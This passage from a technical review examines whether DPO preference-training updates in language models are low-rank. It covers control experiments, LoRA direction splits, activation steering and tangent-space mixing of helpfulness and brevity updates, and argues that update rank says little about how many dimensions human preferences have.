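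| Random matrix | 92.8% | 71.6% | 43.6% | 0.6% |

The DPO update has a few strong directions, as its low stable rank indicates, but it is not low-rank in the usual sense, because more than half of the possible directions are needed to account for 90% of the sum of its squared singular values. The strong directions do not result from learning preferences. The model trained on real choices favoured the chosen answer in 65% of about 190 held-out pairs, compared with 51% for the control, yet the two updates have almost identical spectra. Training on scrambled text, which contains little to learn beyond word frequencies, produced an even more concentrated update.

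The two DPO updates also point in similar directions. Altaf compared the 16 strongest directions of each, using an overlap measure that is 1 for identical sets and 0.02 to 0.04 for random ones. The real update had an overlap of 0.27 with the control and 0.28 with a second run on real preferences. The control shares its unswapped pairs with the real data. The experiment also covers only one small model, which learned the preferences only moderately well, and a model that learned them more thoroughly might show a clearer difference.

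For other models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, *GRRR* (2026) reports that updates from supervised training and reinforcement learning had stable ranks from 6.6 to at least 382. The original weights typically had stable ranks between 109 and 184, so some updates were concentrated in far fewer directions than the weights, while others were spread across more.

Rounding can also distort the count in published models. In the open model OLMo 2 1B, the DPO stage changed the weights by less than half a percent of their size, and 39% of the stored values did not change at all. Only 13% of the update's directions were stronger than rounding errors could produce, so Altaf draws no conclusion about preference training from that model.

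Some researchers measure the full weight matrices instead of the updates. *GRRR* finds that training leaves the singular values of these matrices almost unchanged. However, a test by Altaf shows that an update can barely change such measures and still greatly affect performance. Adding a random update of the same size as the real one to Qwen3-0.6B changed the effective rank of its weights by only 0.5%, but reduced its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%.

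### Restoring the effect with part of the change

A direct way to find out how many directions matter is to keep some, delete the rest and test the model. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) did this with activations. Copying activations from Llama 3.2 Instruct into the base model made the base model's behaviour more aligned, and copying only the leading part of a singular value decomposition could produce the full effect. This is evidence that a low-dimensional change in activations can be enough, but it comes from one model family and part of one data set. The Instruct model was also trained on example answers, so preference training may not account for the whole effect.

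Steering along a fixed direction can weaken a model's general capabilities. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adding such a direction substantially recovered aligned behaviour in two models, but two methods that intervened only when activations fell below a threshold preserved these capabilities better. These experiments did not isolate the effect of preference training either.

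Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, decomposed the DPO updates themselves. They used LoRA, a less resource-intensive form of training that freezes the original weights and adds an update of limited rank, here at most 64, to each matrix. In one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the median effective rank was about 42 at the end of training. Because the researchers set the limit of 64 themselves, the experiment cannot show that DPO needs no more than 64 directions.

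The researchers divided each final update into its 16 strongest directions and the remaining 48, and loaded each part into the base model separately. One training run favoured short, direct tasks, and the other favoured tasks with several steps. The tests covered tasks like those in training, tasks that required transfer to new problems, and trick tasks designed to expose shortcuts. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers, averaged over two wordings of each test.

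| Training and test | Base model | Full update | 16 strongest directions | Remaining directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, similar tasks | 14.5 | 22.8 | 0.9 | 14.5 |
| Direct, transfer tasks | 6.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| Direct, trick tasks | 29.2 | 50.0 | 13.2 | 28.9 |
| Several steps, similar tasks | 14.5 | 23.0 | 4.3 | 14.5 |
| Several steps, transfer tasks | 6.2 | 2.1 | 16.0 | 6.2 |
| Several steps, trick tasks | 29.2 | 49.9 | 45.0 | 28.2 |

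The strongest directions recovered about 76% of the benefit on trick tasks after training on several steps. After training on direct tasks, they left the model worse than the base model on all three tests. They beat the full update on one transfer test, where the full update had reduced accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the strongest directions dominate the change in behaviour. This fits the table, but directions that change behaviour a lot don't necessarily provide a large share of the benefit.

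The weaker directions did almost nothing alone, but adding them to the strongest ones raised accuracy on similar tasks from 0.9% to 22.8% in the direct run. The two sets of directions interact, so the gain cannot be divided between them. The scoring may partly explain this, because it would have marked a correct answer wrong if the model omitted a fixed marker before it.

Zhang and colleagues also restricted the update to its 16 strongest directions after every training step. On similar tasks, the restricted models gained 17% and 32% as much as models trained without the restriction. On trick tasks they gained 5% and 9% as much, and on transfer tasks they scored below the base model. When the team deleted the 16 strongest directions after every step, all scores were identical to the base model's, probably because this deleted nearly everything the model had learned. All these tests used synthetic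 tasks with checkable answers, so they don't show how many directions are needed for tone, tact or other qualities that people judge in conversation.

### Separate directions for helpfulness and brevity

Instead of splitting one update, Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, trained two and added them. One came from choices that favoured helpful answers and the other from choices that favoured less wordy ones. With θ₀ for the original weights of the model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the combined model is

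θ = θ₀ + λ₁ τ_help + λ₂ τ_brief

where the τ are the two updates and the λ set how strongly each applies. Adding updates in this way can fail because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Erdogan therefore also trained a version that replaces the network with its tangent, the linear approximation around the original weights. In the tangent version, the effects of two updates on the output add up exactly.

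The table shows how often each model gave the preferred answer a higher average log-probability per word or word piece, in percent.

| λ₁ (helpful), λ₂ (brief) | Ordinary DPO, helpful | Ordinary DPO, brief | Tangent version, helpful | Tangent version, brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 79.9 | 27.9 | 78.6 | 30.5 |
| 0, 1 | 71.0 | 39.1 | 69.3 | 39.6 |
| 1, 1 | 42.3 | 46.1 | 79.2 | 36.5 |
| 1, 5 | 44.9 | 43.7 | 73.9 | 41.9 |

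With ordinary DPO, adding the two updates reduced accuracy on helpfulness to 42.3%, lower than with either update alone. The tangent version kept it at 79.2% and allowed a gradual trade-off between helpfulness and brevity. But no mixture favoured the briefer answer even half the time.

A second evaluation, in which a reward model scored newly written answers, is harder to trust. The ordinary DPO model (λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0) scored 31.5, 50.5 and 51.3 for helpfulness in three series of tests, even though it should give the same answers each time because the procedure always picks the most probable next word.

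In most layers, the helpfulness and brevity updates had a cosine close to zero, which Erdogan takes as evidence that the model handles the two preferences separately. However, unrelated vectors with millions of entries are also nearly perpendicular, and the fall in helpfulness under ordinary DPO shows that nearly perpendicular updates can still interfere. Erdogan does not measure the rank of either update. Any training run, however complex its data, defines a single direction in the space of all weights because it moves them from one point to another, but the update can still have full rank in every matrix.

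### Why low-rank training does not imply low-rank preferences

Even if DPO reliably produced low-rank updates, a single direction could serve many preferences at once. A rank-one update to a matrix W has the form u vᵀ. For an input h, the layer's output changes from W h to

W h + (v · h) u

The layer's output therefore moves only along u, by an amount that depends on the input. Later layers can turn this movement into different wording, more caution and a calmer tone. The Assistant Axis has broad effects like these, and a similar direction exists before assistant training. If a model already has a character that meets fifty separate wishes, training could satisfy them all by moving the model towards that character.

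A few examples can also dominate an update. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how much each preference pair contributed to training in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. At first, the top 10% of pairs had about 11% of the weight. Within three epochs (passes through the data), their share rose to 44–52%. Strong directions in an update could therefore reflect the subjects and wording of those pairs rather than values expressed throughout the data set.

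DPO also fits one score to everyone's choices, so its update contains no separate weights for individual people. If the population split evenly on every pair and each pair had one person's choice as its label, the labels would be much like Altaf's half-swapped control labels, which contain no overall preference. Those control labels produced nearly the same spectrum as real preferences, so a concentrated update would not be evidence that these people agree or that they differ along only a few directions.

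A more informative experiment would train copies of one model on simulated choices that depend on one, five or fifty independent qualities, keeping the prompts and answers the same. If the rank of the update did not rise with the number of qualities, researchers could not use it to estimate how many dimensions human preferences have.
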